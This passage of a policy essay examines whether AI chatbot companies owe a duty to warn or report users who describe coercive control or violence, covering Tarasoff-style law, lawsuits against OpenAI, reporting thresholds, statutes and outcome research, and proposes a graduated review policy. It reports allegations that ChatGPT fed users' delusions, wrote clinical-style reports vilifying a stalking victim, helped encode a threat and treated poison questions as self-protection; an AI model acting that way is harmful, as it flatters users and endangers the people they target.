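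Even planned violence may not trigger a therapist's duty to act. In *Ewing*, the parents' lawyers asked whether a therapist would have to act on a plan to slap or pinch someone, and the court answered that the risk must be of grave bodily injury. Many controlling men shove or slap a partner from time to time to remind her of the rules. Those assaults are crimes and help to keep her frightened, but each may be too minor to meet the test. Stark criticised the police for the same habit of judging incidents one at a time.

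The next table applies three of the tests to things a man might tell his therapist about his wife. The answers are predictions, since none of the cases described here was about coercive control alone.

| What he tells his therapist | California: must the therapist act? | Washington: must the therapist act? | Canada: may the therapist disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He chooses her friends and checks her phone, and has never hurt her | No | Probably not | Probably not, unless the psychological harm is severe |
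| He does this and shoves her when she breaks a rule | Probably not | Possibly, if the violence is getting worse | Probably not |
| He has choked her before and she has just left him, but he makes no threat | No | Quite possibly | Possibly, if something makes the danger urgent |
| He imagines killing her but says he never would | Probably not | It depends on his history | Probably not |
| He says he will kill her unless she comes back, and the therapist believes him | Yes | Yes | Probably |

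The man who has choked his wife is the most troubling case. He has two of the main risk factors for killing a partner, yet California's statute doesn't require his therapist to act, because he has said nothing about what he will do. The legislature chose this result deliberately. It wanted therapists to respond to threats they hear, but not to be liable for their predictions, because these are often wrong. As a result, a man who is careful about what he says can be extremely dangerous without triggering the duty.

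Threats in a controlling relationship are often conditional. A man who says he will kill his wife if she leaves may never need to carry out the threat, because it keeps her at home. A therapist could still reasonably regard it as serious, particularly if the man has been violent before. Imminence is harder to judge, since the danger may be remote while she obeys and become urgent when she prepares to leave. A therapist who had decided that the threat was not urgent would have to reconsider on hearing that she had rented a flat.

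A man can also exert powerful control over his wife by threatening to publish intimate photos, report her to the immigration authorities, take the children or kill himself. None of these is a threat of physical violence against another person, so none would meet the California test. The Canadian test is slightly broader, because a judge could decide that publishing the photos would cause serious psychological harm. Separately, a therapist may seek hospital treatment to protect a patient who threatens suicide, and therapists generally have duties to report child abuse.

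Suppose the users in the four sample conversations had told a therapist what they told the chatbot. The man in conversation A has threatened only a character, so there is nobody to warn. The man in conversation B has a real woman in mind, but the ruling on Dwayne White suggests that a story about punishing her would not by itself create a duty to warn or protect her. His therapist would want to know whether he could tell the story apart from his plans, whether he had ever hurt her and whether he had been near her office. If he said he had bought a gun and was going to use it on her, the duty would arise in California as well as Washington. The woman in conversation D threatens nobody, and a therapist would learn from a question or two that the words are her former husband's.

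The man in conversation C wants his wife to share her phone's location. He has not mentioned violence, so his therapist would have no duty to warn her and would normally have to keep what he said confidential. She would learn little from a warning, because he is about to ask her himself. If he told the therapist that he had already put a tracker in her car in case she went to see another man, she could learn something from a warning that she didn't know and might badly need to know. But he would still have made no threat of physical violence, so in California his therapist would still have no duty to warn her.

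## When AI companies report users, and whether the law requires it

Chatbot companies already choose to report some users to the police. Shooting victims, a stalking victim and a Canadian province are asking American courts to hold OpenAI liable for failing to act on what it knew. The judges in these cases have ruled on procedure and emergency measures, but not on whether an AI company must warn or protect people its users might attack.

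### Should a company have a therapist's duty?

Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, argues that AI companies should have a narrow version of the duty in *Tarasoff*. She made this argument in Lawfare in April 2026 and again in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), which Fortune republished in May. She points out that people tell chatbots about violent thoughts and failing relationships, and that most companies run software that flags worrying conversations. A company may therefore know about a danger that nobody else can see.

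But storing a user's message does not give a company the kind of knowledge that mattered in *Tarasoff*, where a psychologist had heard Poddar's plan and concluded that he was dangerous. Lior therefore limits her proposed duty to users whom software has flagged and a human has reviewed. She concedes that this gives companies a reason to stop looking, since a chat that nobody reads could never trigger the duty. She expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse when serious harm is foreseeable. They might well do so for open threats of murder, but a company that declined to search for coercive control would have a better excuse, because the search would mostly flag innocent people.

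Companies can also act on what they know by restricting an account, alerting the police or contacting someone the user has nominated for emergencies. Unlike Colello's therapist, they can't get a user into hospital, and they may not know his real name, let alone his wife's. They can close his account, which a therapist has no equivalent for, but he can open another one.

Lior thinks the duty would be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists because companies owe their users less confidentiality. Weaker confidentiality means that an American company may usually disclose a threat, but not that it must. A bartender who hears a customer threaten his wife has not promised the customer secrecy, but generally has no duty to warn the wife. In *Tarasoff*, the duty came from the therapist's relationship with the patient and applied despite the confidentiality owed to him.

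Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that conversations with AI might deserve the legal protection that therapy has. If the law granted that protection, companies would find it harder to refuse a therapist's duty to warn. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, raised this problem in remarks quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026). He said that a therapist who knows someone will get hurt must warn that person, and wondered whether the same might be appropriate when "someone is substituting chat for a therapist".

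OpenAI's main reply is that it has no such relationship with its users. That is persuasive for someone who uses ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets, but less so for a companion app that sells a continuing relationship, especially if its characters claim to be therapists. Even on such an app, nobody with clinical training has examined the user or can ask him later whether he meant what he said.

A court may not need to find a special relationship if a company's chatbot helped with the harm, because the old rule that nobody has to control another person's conduct mainly protects bystanders. The stalking victim's lawyers begin with a claim of negligent entrustment, the same claim made against someone who lends a car to a driver he knows is drunk. On that theory, a company could be liable for the message its chatbot writes in conversation C, where a man wants his wife's location, even if it had no duty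 to warn her about him.

Prediction is harder for companies than for therapists. Courts can judge a therapist against the rest of the profession, but content reviewers have no comparable profession or shared standard. Lior accepts that reviewers are not clinicians and would make many false accusations. They would also make far more of them than therapists do. If a service had 500 million users and one in 10,000 wrote something in a year that a cautious reviewer would report, the police would receive 50,000 reports, or about 137 a day. If the company could lose a lawsuit for staying silent but would rarely lose one for reporting the wrong person, it would have a strong incentive to send them all.

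Lior would start with the most serious and credible threats that a human has reviewed. This limit is reasonable and avoids most of the false alarms, but it means the duty she proposes would do little for a woman whose partner controls her without threatening to hurt her.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Employees discussed whether to tell the police and decided against it. According to Lior, OpenAI said the chats had not met its threshold for reporting, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others.

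The case fits Lior's proposal well, since software had flagged the user and people had reviewed the flag. It also shows the weakness of a ban, because a second account remained active after OpenAI removed the first, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

After the shooting, Altman wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". In a letter to the Canadian government that February, OpenAI said it had made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a method or a date. It said it would have reported the account under the new criteria. It also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, and to set up a direct contact with Canadian police. None of this is a legal admission. American courts generally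 don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, because that would discourage companies from making them.

The facts so far come from OpenAI's own statements and press reports that it has not disputed. The allegations in the lawsuits go further. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* describes a similar allegation by British Columbia's government about the company's leadership. If these allegations are true, the employees who assessed the danger did not decide what to do about it.

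Some of the alleged evidence is violent fiction. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*, based on a complaint unsealed in December, reports an allegation that ChatGPT wrote such stories for her. After the massacre, those stories look like rehearsal. But many people who never hurt anyone also ask for violent stories, and a reviewer in June 2025 had to judge hers without knowing about the February attack. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many accounts it banned that summer for similar content, or how many of those users went on to attack someone, so we can't tell from this case how often a report would have been justified.

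OpenAI argues that the plaintiffs quote the chats selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of the user's prompts and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help. These figures help OpenAI argue that ChatGPT didn't encourage her, but they are less helpful on whether the company had been warned, because 1,800 refusals to one person are a reason for somebody to look at the account. OpenAI also says that after a run of cautious replies she said she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. So the refusals may have worked as intended and still moved her to a service that had no record of her history.

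OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the cases in September, filing dozens of motions by Weichel's count in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). A newer motion became public on 7 December with most of its redactions removed. OpenAI had filed it some weeks earlier, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. In the motion, the company denies that it has the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. That wording gives OpenAI a fallback argument, because even if a judge compared ChatGPT to a therapist, California's statute would require a threat against someone identifiable.

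The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, has not ruled on that argument. On 3 December she refused to keep the chats in the complaints secret, apart from operational guidance on weapons and references to third parties. OpenAI had argued that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law on the privacy of electronic messages, prevented the chats from being released. She found that OpenAI had not shown the Act applies to ChatGPT.

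Her finding could affect whom companies may warn. In an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury, a company covered by the Act may volunteer the contents of messages to the government, but that exception doesn't allow it to tell a partner. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, companies have more freedom to warn a potential victim directly. However, Corley was deciding only whether to seal court papers, and another judge could disagree.

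OpenAI is making the same argument in a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where it denies that it could have known of the gunman's plans or had a duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In another case, about a man who killed his mother, a federal judge refused to pause the lawsuit while similar ones continued in state court. According to the Daily Journal, the judge said that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and that these may differ between suicide and violence against others. He did not decide whether OpenAI had failed in any duty.

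### A stalking victim's warning

In the case closest to coercive control, *Doe v. OpenAI*, an anonymous woman sued in San Francisco on 9 April 2026 over her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur. Her lawyers' *Complaint* (Edelson PC, 2026) gives only her side. Doe had not seen his chats, so she relies on what he sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, and emails with OpenAI on which he had copied her.

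She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were after him. When she ended the relationship, he had ChatGPT analyse the break-up, and it produced dozens of reports in clinical language. One gave him 96% for integrity and her 26%. He allegedly sent such reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients, and tried to isolate her.

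Her lawyers quote emails showing that on 28 August 2025 OpenAI deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and the company upheld its decision the same day. The next day it apologised and restored his access. Over the following days he wrote to its safety team about his subscription and linked to a report on Doe that used her full name. OpenAI replied that he should check that he had logged into the right account.

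On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself. She named him as her stalker, explained how he was using ChatGPT against her and asked the company to ban him. A support worker replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more. Over the next two months he left her threatening messages and used ChatGPT to encode one of them. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, then ordered his release because the state had been too slow to move him to a mental health facility.

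Doe's case is weakest on the decision to restore his account. Her lawyers say that the account contained a conversation called "Violence list expansion" when an employee reviewed and restored it. But Doe knows of that title from a screenshot he sent her around 25 September, almost four weeks after the account was restored, and the conversation may not have existed in August. The emails also don't explain why OpenAI restored the account, and the original flag could have been a mistake, since his supposed research included alarming titles about breathing and suffocation. The chats should settle these questions if the case continues.

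Her November warning is a much stronger part of the case. As the woman he was harassing, she could describe what he did outside the chat, and OpenAI could have checked her warning against his account without relying on a detector or guessing whether a story was real. A duty to investigate such warnings would require far less surveillance than a duty to search for abusers. Some warnings would be false, because a controlling man could accuse his partner to cut her off from a chatbot she confides in. The company would therefore have to look for support in the reported account before acting, and avoid revealing what it found to the person who complained.

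Her warning described harassment and humiliation but no threat of physical violence, so it wouldn't have triggered a California therapist's duty. She needed OpenAI to stop producing the reports and keep the evidence, not to tell her that he was dangerous. In her lawsuit she asks for prompt review of credible stalking reports, records of earlier safety flags that staff can't ignore or reverse without a documented reason, and a ban on clinical-style analyses of identifiable people. That ban would have helped her even if nobody had judged how dangerous he was.

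OpenAI told a newspaper that it had identified and suspended the relevant accounts, according to Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend*. In the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), Doe still asked for an emergency order requiring the company to keep her alleged stalker off its products and make sure that he had not opened new accounts. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Temporary orders like this keep things as they are until a judge can hear both sides. Kahn did not find that Doe's allegations were true or that OpenAI had owed her a duty.

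### Hearing one side of a marriage

In November 2026 James Gates, from North Carolina, sued OpenAI over his wife Cheryl's use of ChatGPT. According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, he alleges that she used it for work and household questions before asking it about her marriage. He says it fed her mistaken belief that he was spying on her and planned to leave her and her children with nothing. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports his further allegations that it fed a delusion that he was abusive, and then gave her a personalised plan to kill him.

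He alleges that she asked about a poisonous plant on the pretext that he might use it on her, and that ChatGPT treated her questions as self-protection. He went to the police after finding a handwritten note that appeared to list poisons and doses. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave the police information for their investigation.

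No court has found that she tried to poison him or that he abused her, and the end of the prosecution doesn't prove her innocent. His lawsuit doesn't prove that her fears were delusions, since a woman whose husband really did watch her and threaten to leave her penniless would describe him in much the same words.

A reviewer who believed the early messages from James Gates's wife might have wanted to report him for abusing her. If his allegations are true, that would have sent the police after the person in danger. But dismissing the messages might have meant treating a frightened woman as paranoid. Her later questions about poison would have been better grounds for concern, because they were about a way of killing someone and a reviewer could have acted on them without deciding which spouse was the abuser.

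The man in Doe's case also presented himself as the victim. He told OpenAI that his work on her arose from "the greatest relational abuse" he had ever suffered, and ChatGPT wrote reports accusing her of manipulation and psychological abuse. A program designed to identify victims of coercive control could easily have classified him as one and directed him to a support service. ChatGPT had only his account, and each report made that account look more like an expert's conclusion.

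### When companies say they will report

OpenAI now publishes the most definite threshold. In August 2025 it wrote that it might refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026 its policy, as quoted by NPR (2026), was "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The newer wording is firmer and no longer specifies serious physical harm, but it is still a statement in a blog post, which a victim could not easily enforce.

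The table compares this with the other companies' published policies as of 2025. Most are privacy terms that permit disclosure but do not commit the company to it.

| Company | When it may tell the authorities | Coercive control without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It says it notifies police of an imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Unlikely to qualify, because harm that builds up over months is rarely imminent |
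| Google | It may inform a government agency if it reasonably believes it can prevent a death or serious physical harm | Unlikely to qualify without a physical danger |
| Anthropic | It may disclose data if it decides this is necessary to protect anyone's health and safety | Permitted if it judges the danger serious enough, but not promised |
| Character.AI and Replika | They may disclose data to protect the safety of users or other people | Possibly permitted, but not promised |

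None of these companies commits to reporting coercive control when there is no threat. The broader clauses would allow it, but users can't tell from them what would lead to a report, and partners can't count on one being made. What the men in conversations A to C have typed so far would not meet OpenAI's threshold. The man in conversation B, who punishes a character named after his former partner, might meet it if he wrote outside the story that he was going to her office tonight to hurt her.

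A published threshold also reveals little about what a company does in practice. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and that the company never restricted the account before his son killed himself. If that is right, Google's systems detected a possible problem, but the company had no effective way of responding. The number of flags that led to a review, a suspension or a report would be more informative than the wording of policies, but companies rarely publish such figures.

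Companies can also respond to coercive control by enforcing their usage policies. OpenAI's policies, as Doe's lawyers quote them, prohibit harassment, intimidation and profiling people without their permission. A user who breaks those rules can lose his account even when nothing he has written meets the threshold for a report. For most of the conduct Doe described in November, enforcing those rules would have been more useful than a report.

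### The statutes

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was among the first American laws written for companion chatbots. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a published protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must also make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think it was human. Users known to be children get extra protections, including reminders to take a break at least every three hours.

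SB 243 contains nothing equivalent for a user who threatens somebody else. From July 2027, operators must send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, but the reports will contain counts of crisis referrals and can't identify users. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. A partner subjected to coercive control would first have to show that the company broke one of the Act's rules, none of which requires it to protect her. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also focuses on suicide and self-harm.

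This focus can leave out the victim in a controlling relationship. A man who tells his AI companion that he will kill himself if his wife leaves should receive a crisis number, which he may well need. But if he has made the same threat to her to keep her at home, the law gives the company no instructions about her.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 is more relevant because controlling or coercive behaviour is one of its priority offences. Services covered by the Act must assess the risk that people will use them to commit or facilitate these offences, and take proportionate steps to reduce it. But Parliament designed the Act mainly for social media and search engines, so a chatbot can fall outside it if it talks privately to one user and doesn't search the web or let users share content. Ofcom, the regulator, has said that the Act covers sites where users share chatbots they have made, so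 characters published on Character.AI are easier to regulate than a private conversation on another app.

In February 2026 the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Conversation A would still not be illegal content, because punishing a fictional girlfriend isn't an offence under section 76. The Act also doesn't require companies to tell the police about abusers. Its duty to report content to the authorities applies to child sexual exploitation and abuse.

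European Union law already contains a broader reporting duty. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' content must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. The company doesn't have to search for such crimes, and a suspicion is enough to require a report, which avoids some of the argument about prediction. Whether a private chat with an AI system counts as hosted content is unsettled. If it does, a man's message saying that he choked his wife last night could legally require the company to report him, but a message saying that he chooses her friends and checks her phone every evening probably would not.

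## What happens when police or a partner are told, and how a platform could set its rules

Suppose a chatbot company correctly reports to the police that a man has choked his wife. Whether she is safer afterwards depends on what the police do, how he reacts and whether anyone asked her first. Nobody seems to have studied what happens after chatbot companies make reports. The closest evidence comes from laws that require doctors and others to report abuse, a randomised trial of arrest, and a British scheme that tells people about a partner's violent past.

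### When someone else reports the abuse

Most American states require health workers to report injuries caused by a partner, and few let the victim refuse. Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, surveyed 2,462 people waiting to chat with an adviser at the National Domestic Violence Hotline in spring 2015. About 8% had asked for help from somebody who then told an authority what they had said. Of these, about 63% said the report had made things worse (51% said much worse), 20% noticed no difference, and 17% said it had made things better (2% said much better).

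Some survivors described retaliation. One wrote that involving the police had made the abuser angrier, and that he "keeps coming after me knowing he gets away with it". Others lost their children to child protection services. Another survivor confided in a victims' advocate, who passed some of it to a prosecutor. The prosecutor wanted a much harsher punishment than the survivor did, and the survivor never trusted anyone in that kind of job again. Only white women described anything good about police or court involvement. Women of colour described retaliation, being arrested themselves, or no change.

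These results probably make reporting look worse than it is. People contact a hotline because they still need help, so survivors who were safe after a report were less likely to contact it. Some of the harm also came from child protection cases, which a platform's report to the police might not start. But distrust of the police extends beyond people with experience of mandatory reports. WSCADV's *National Survey* summarises another of the hotline's surveys, in which more than half of 637 women said that calling the police would make things worse.

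A smaller study in Norway found nearly the opposite. Vølstad, Douglas and Vatnar (2025), in *Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence*, questioned 86 victims, 39 of whom had experienced a report by a professional. Of those 39, 64% agreed they were better off overall, and only 13% disagreed. The benefits victims mentioned included restraining orders, personal alarms and an end to the violence. But 42% reported negative consequences, such as further threats and false accusations from the partner.

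Consent may explain part of the difference. In the Norwegian study, 21 of the 39 participants had agreed to every report, 12 had experienced reports both with and without their consent, and six had never consented. Vølstad and colleagues did not compare these groups, so this is a guess. They also recruited participants through shelters, treatment services and the police, and nearly all had already left the abusive relationship. A chatbot company would usually be reporting without the partner's consent, as happened to those six, because the partner may not know that the user has the app.

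The two studies give opposite answers under the rule for acting, which compares the benefit of a correct report with the harm of a wrong one. If the American figures applied to chatbot reports, the average improvement would have to matter nearly four times as much as the average worsening for correct reports to do any good overall. Correct reports would probably help if the Norwegian figures applied. To settle this, a company would need to know what happens to the women after a report and whether support reaches them along with the police. Improving its detector wouldn't provide that information.

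The possibility of a report also affects people whose abuse is never reported. In the survey by Lippy and colleagues, 35% of respondents had not asked someone for help because they feared that person would have to report it. Helpers had warned 341 respondents about this duty, and 61% of those changed what they said as a result. *Mandatory Reporting of Domestic Violence* (2018), by Jordan and Pritchard, surveyed 388 women in Kentucky who had used domestic violence shelters. Almost two in five said they would have been less likely to contact a shelter if they had known a report would follow. These women had all reached a shelter, so the survey missed anyone who had stayed away because of a possible report.

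### Arrest in Milwaukee

In 1987 and 1988, police in Milwaukee took part in an experiment on minor domestic assaults. When officers had grounds to arrest a suspect, they phoned the researchers, who opened a sealed envelope containing a randomly assigned instruction to arrest him or only warn him. The officers followed the instruction in 98% of cases. Lawrence Sherman, who ran the experiment, later searched death records for all 1,125 victims.

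After 23 years, 9.3% of the victims whose partners had been arrested had died, compared with 5.7% of those whose partners had received a warning. The risk of death was 64% higher after an arrest, though the confidence interval ran from 2% to 163%. The increase was 98% among Black victims and 9% among white victims.

Most of the 91 deaths were from heart disease and other illnesses. Only three were murders, and the murder rate was the same in both groups, so retaliatory murder doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that seeing a partner arrested may have added to the victims' traumatic stress and damaged their health over many years, but they had no measurements to test this. They had not predicted the result, and no one has repeated the follow-up in another city.

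Victims' advocates in Wisconsin called the study "flawed" because it applied old data to present-day policing, according to the National Center for Health Research's *Study Finds Link Between Abuse Victims’ Deaths, Abuser Arrests*. Their objection has some force because police released most of the arrested men within hours, prosecutors charged only about 5% of them, and victims today may get more support. But the study is harder to dismiss than a survey because arrests were randomised, so the arrested men were not simply the more dangerous ones.

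Other evidence favours arrest. Across six American trials, including the one in Milwaukee, arrest slightly reduced repeat violence on average, although among unemployed suspects it had no effect or increased reoffending. In the 11-city study of murdered women, an abuser's earlier arrest was associated with a lower risk that he would kill his partner. The Milwaukee experiment excluded serious violence, so its result is a poor reason to ignore a man who says he is about to kill his wife. It is a stronger argument against sending police to a couple over a shove that the man mentioned to a chatbot a month ago.

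### Warning a partner under Clare's Law

A company might prefer to warn the partner and let her decide what to do. England and Wales have had a police scheme for warning partners since 2014, known as Clare's Law after a woman whose former boyfriend killed her. It lets people ask the police whether a partner has a history of abuse. If the police think someone is in danger, they can also tell her without being asked.

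*Clare's Law 10 years on* (Hadjimatheou, 2025) reports that 82% of the people who received this information were satisfied with the service. Most already knew something about their partner's past, but 70% of those who did still learned something new. Some said it helped them stop blaming themselves, because they saw that their partner had treated other women the same way.

A frightening disclosure can also leave someone worse off. Hadjimatheou found that 34% of respondents had received no information about support from the police, and that about 5% said they were terrified and had lost faith in the system's ability to protect them. Police make recipients sign confidentiality agreements, so some felt unable to talk to anybody about what they had learned. Police have also wrongly told women there was nothing to worry about, and in Wiltshire at least two of them later suffered serious injuries.

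There is little evidence on whether disclosures make people safer, as distinct from whether people are satisfied with them. Barlow, Renehan and Walklate (2021), in *Clare's Law & Domestic Violence Disclosure Schemes*, surveyed and interviewed survivors. Among those whose outcomes the survey recorded, 11 had ended the relationship after a disclosure, only two of them immediately, and five had stayed. Women who were warned without asking, or because a relative had asked, stayed longer than women who had requested the information themselves. Perhaps the women who asked were already thinking of leaving. An unsolicited warning from a chatbot company would be more like the warnings given to women who had not asked.

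South Yorkshire Police (2026) checked what happened after 76 disclosures in January 2023. By the end of that year, the force had recorded another domestic abuse offence by the same suspect against 26 of the recipients, or 34%. The figure shows that many women remained in danger, but not whether the warnings helped, because nobody knows how many similar women would have suffered further abuse without one. A disclosure could also raise the figure by encouraging a woman to report later offences. Researchers at the University of Leeds are studying the scheme's effectiveness until March 2028 (*The Domestic Violence Disclosure Scheme Project*).

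*Assessing vulnerabilities in the Domestic Violence Disclosure Scheme*, by Duggan and Grace, recounts an objection from an inquiry in the Australian state of Victoria that such schemes leave the victim responsible for keeping herself safe. South Australia's scheme partly answers this by giving specialists a larger role. A domestic violence worker contacts every applicant, and a police officer attends the meeting only to read out the disclosure and answer legal questions. The worker then stays to help the applicant plan what to do. *The South Australian Domestic Violence Disclosure Scheme 2018-2024*, by Hadjimatheou and Seymour (2024), reports that 99% of clients who answered a survey were satisfied, compared with 64% of people who had applied for or received a disclosure in England and Wales. Only 269 of the 1,064 South Australian clients responded, so satisfaction among all clients may be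 lower, but the gap is large.

### Finding the partner

Disclosure under Clare's Law starts with a known couple and a police record, while a chatbot company starts with a user, who may have signed up under a false name, and a phrase such as "my wife". The company might have his email address, approximate location and the name on his bank card. It would rarely have her name or phone number, and it can't tell from the text whether she exists.

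The platform could still misidentify the former partner in Conversation B, although finding her seems easier because the character has her name and workplace. Several women at a large company may share a first name, and the user may have changed one of the details. If the platform contacted the wrong woman, it would tell a stranger that a man fantasised about punishing her. If it identified the right woman but used an old email address, the user might still have access to that account and could read the message.

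The police are better placed than a company to find the user's partner. They can trace the user, check for earlier incidents and speak to his partner alone. In England and Wales, they could also use Clare's Law to tell her about his record, which would be more reliable evidence than a company's interpretation of a story. A company should therefore normally not contact a partner itself, but it can reply if she writes first, as the stalking victim Doe did to OpenAI.

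### Who should define the triggers

McGlynn and colleagues recommend that companies set up referral pathways to "relevant authorities or support services" for conversations that indicate real-world violence, including disclosures of abuse, explicit statements of harm and escalating coercive behaviour. They want survivors' organisations and specialists in gender-based violence to help define what harmful content people can report and what happens after they report it. They also want companies to publish how often and how quickly they respond to these reports.

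It makes sense for the same people to help design referrals. A survivor may recognise an apology after a threat as part of the abuse, when a general content moderator would take it as the end of the argument. Survivors can also tell a company which responses would have put them in danger. They will disagree, as the American and Norwegian surveys suggest, so a company should consult several organisations, including ones that work with migrants and women of colour.

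The recommendation leaves open when a company should choose the police over a support service. Support services have a better record than the police with people who use them willingly. *Effectiveness of UK-based support interventions and services aimed at adults*, a review of 29 British studies, found that 59% of people who used advocacy services and 46% of those who used outreach services reported that the abuse had stopped. Some of the abuse would have stopped anyway, and some of the evaluations had no comparison group. A company can offer such a service to a victim who is using its app, but not to a partner it can't reach.

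### A graduated policy, as an illustration

The following policy illustrates how a company could match its response to the evidence. Nobody has tested it, and the time limits are guesses.

| | Fictional control alone | A real, identifiable target | Disclosed conduct with serious risk factors | A credible, imminent threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | Rules and punishments in a story, with no sign of a real target | A request or story aimed at a particular real person | Outside fiction, the user describes abusing a real partner and mentions a serious risk factor, such as choking or stalking her | Outside fiction, the user makes a believable threat to seriously harm an identifiable person soon |
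| Response | At most, the character objects or leaves | The chatbot refuses to help with control and offers a choice of services | Trained staff read the conversation | The company sends the police an emergency report |
| Who decides | The chatbot | The chatbot | A reviewer trained in domestic abuse, with a second opinion before any restriction | Two trained reviewers, or one if waiting could cost a life |
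| What the company stores beyond the chat | Nothing | An anonymous count | The relevant passage and the decision, for 90 days if no action follows | What it sent, to whom and why, for two years |
| How the user can appeal | By rewriting the reply | By explaining, or by choosing to send the passage to staff | By asking a different reviewer to lift a restriction | To an independent panel, which can make the company correct its report |
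| What the company publishes | The rule, and tests on invented stories | How often it refuses harmful and harmless test requests | The number of reviews, and the share that found a serious danger | The number of reports, how fast it sent them, and how many proved wrong |

The chatbot's responses use only the current conversation, so the company doesn't need a risk score for each account. This means it could not connect a rule from March with a punishment in May. Until somebody shows that fictional control predicts abuse, accepting that limit is more reasonable than searching everybody's history.

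"Identifiable" means the words point to one real person, such as "my wife", even if the company doesn't know who she is. For staff review, a recent separation would not count as a serious risk factor by itself, because many harmless users have just separated. It would count if the user also described closely controlling the partner before she left, since that combination was associated with a ninefold increase in the odds of murder in the 11-city study.

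Short of calling the police, a reviewer could close the case, have the chatbot stop any roleplay about the real woman, or arrange for a helpline worker to join the chat if the user agreed. The reviewer could also describe the case to an outside specialist without naming the user. The platform should not ban him automatically, because he could move to an app that has no record of him. If one user in 10,000 triggered a review each year on the app with ten million users, and each review took an hour, the reviews would take less than one full-time employee's working year. Covering nights and weekends for emergencies would cost much more.

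Appeals are difficult because a user who learns about a review may punish his partner for it. The company should explain the whole policy to everyone at signup, but tell a user about a review only if a reviewer thinks this is safe. Because users can't appeal reviews they don't know about, an outside auditor should check a sample of the secret reviews and be able to order the company to delete its records of them.

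Reviewers who send an emergency report should separate what the user wrote from what they inferred, and say if they don't know whether the woman described exists. They should also ask the police to speak to her alone and not to tell the user which words led to the report. A conditional threat can still be imminent, as when a man who has said he will kill his wife if she leaves then writes that she is packing. Executives responsible for the company's reputation should not be able to overrule the reviewers.

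Users who describe being abused need a different rule. The chatbot can ask such a user whether it is safe to talk and offer her a specialist service, but staff should not read her conversation or contact the police unless she asks them to. An abuser could exploit this by posing as a victim, as the man in Doe's case did when he wrote to OpenAI. The abuser would get a helpline number and avoid a review, but the emergency rule would still apply if he threatened somebody.

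Laws may override parts of the policy. For example, the policy lets a reviewer decide whether to report an admission of serious violence, but the company might have to report it if Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers private chats with an AI system.

### The four conversations under this policy

In conversation A, a man makes rules for an invented girlfriend and punishes her for breaking them. The character may object or leave. No human reads the chat, and the company records nothing about him. If he steps out of the story and says he choked his wife last week for coming home late, a reviewer would read the conversation and look for signs of continuing danger, such as a threat or a gun in the house. If there were none, the reviewer would not call the police. The chatbot would tell him plainly that choking can kill and offer him a service for people who abuse their partners.

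In conversation B, the girlfriend has the name and workplace of the man's former partner. The chatbot would ask whether she is someone he knows. If he says yes, it would stop the scene, offer to continue with an invented character and give him a choice of services. If he says no, it would treat the story as fiction, even though he may be lying. If he says outside the story that he is going to her office tonight to kill her, two reviewers would immediately read the chat and send an emergency report unless something in it showed that the threat was not real. Her name and workplace proved little before the threat, but they would now help the police reach her in time.

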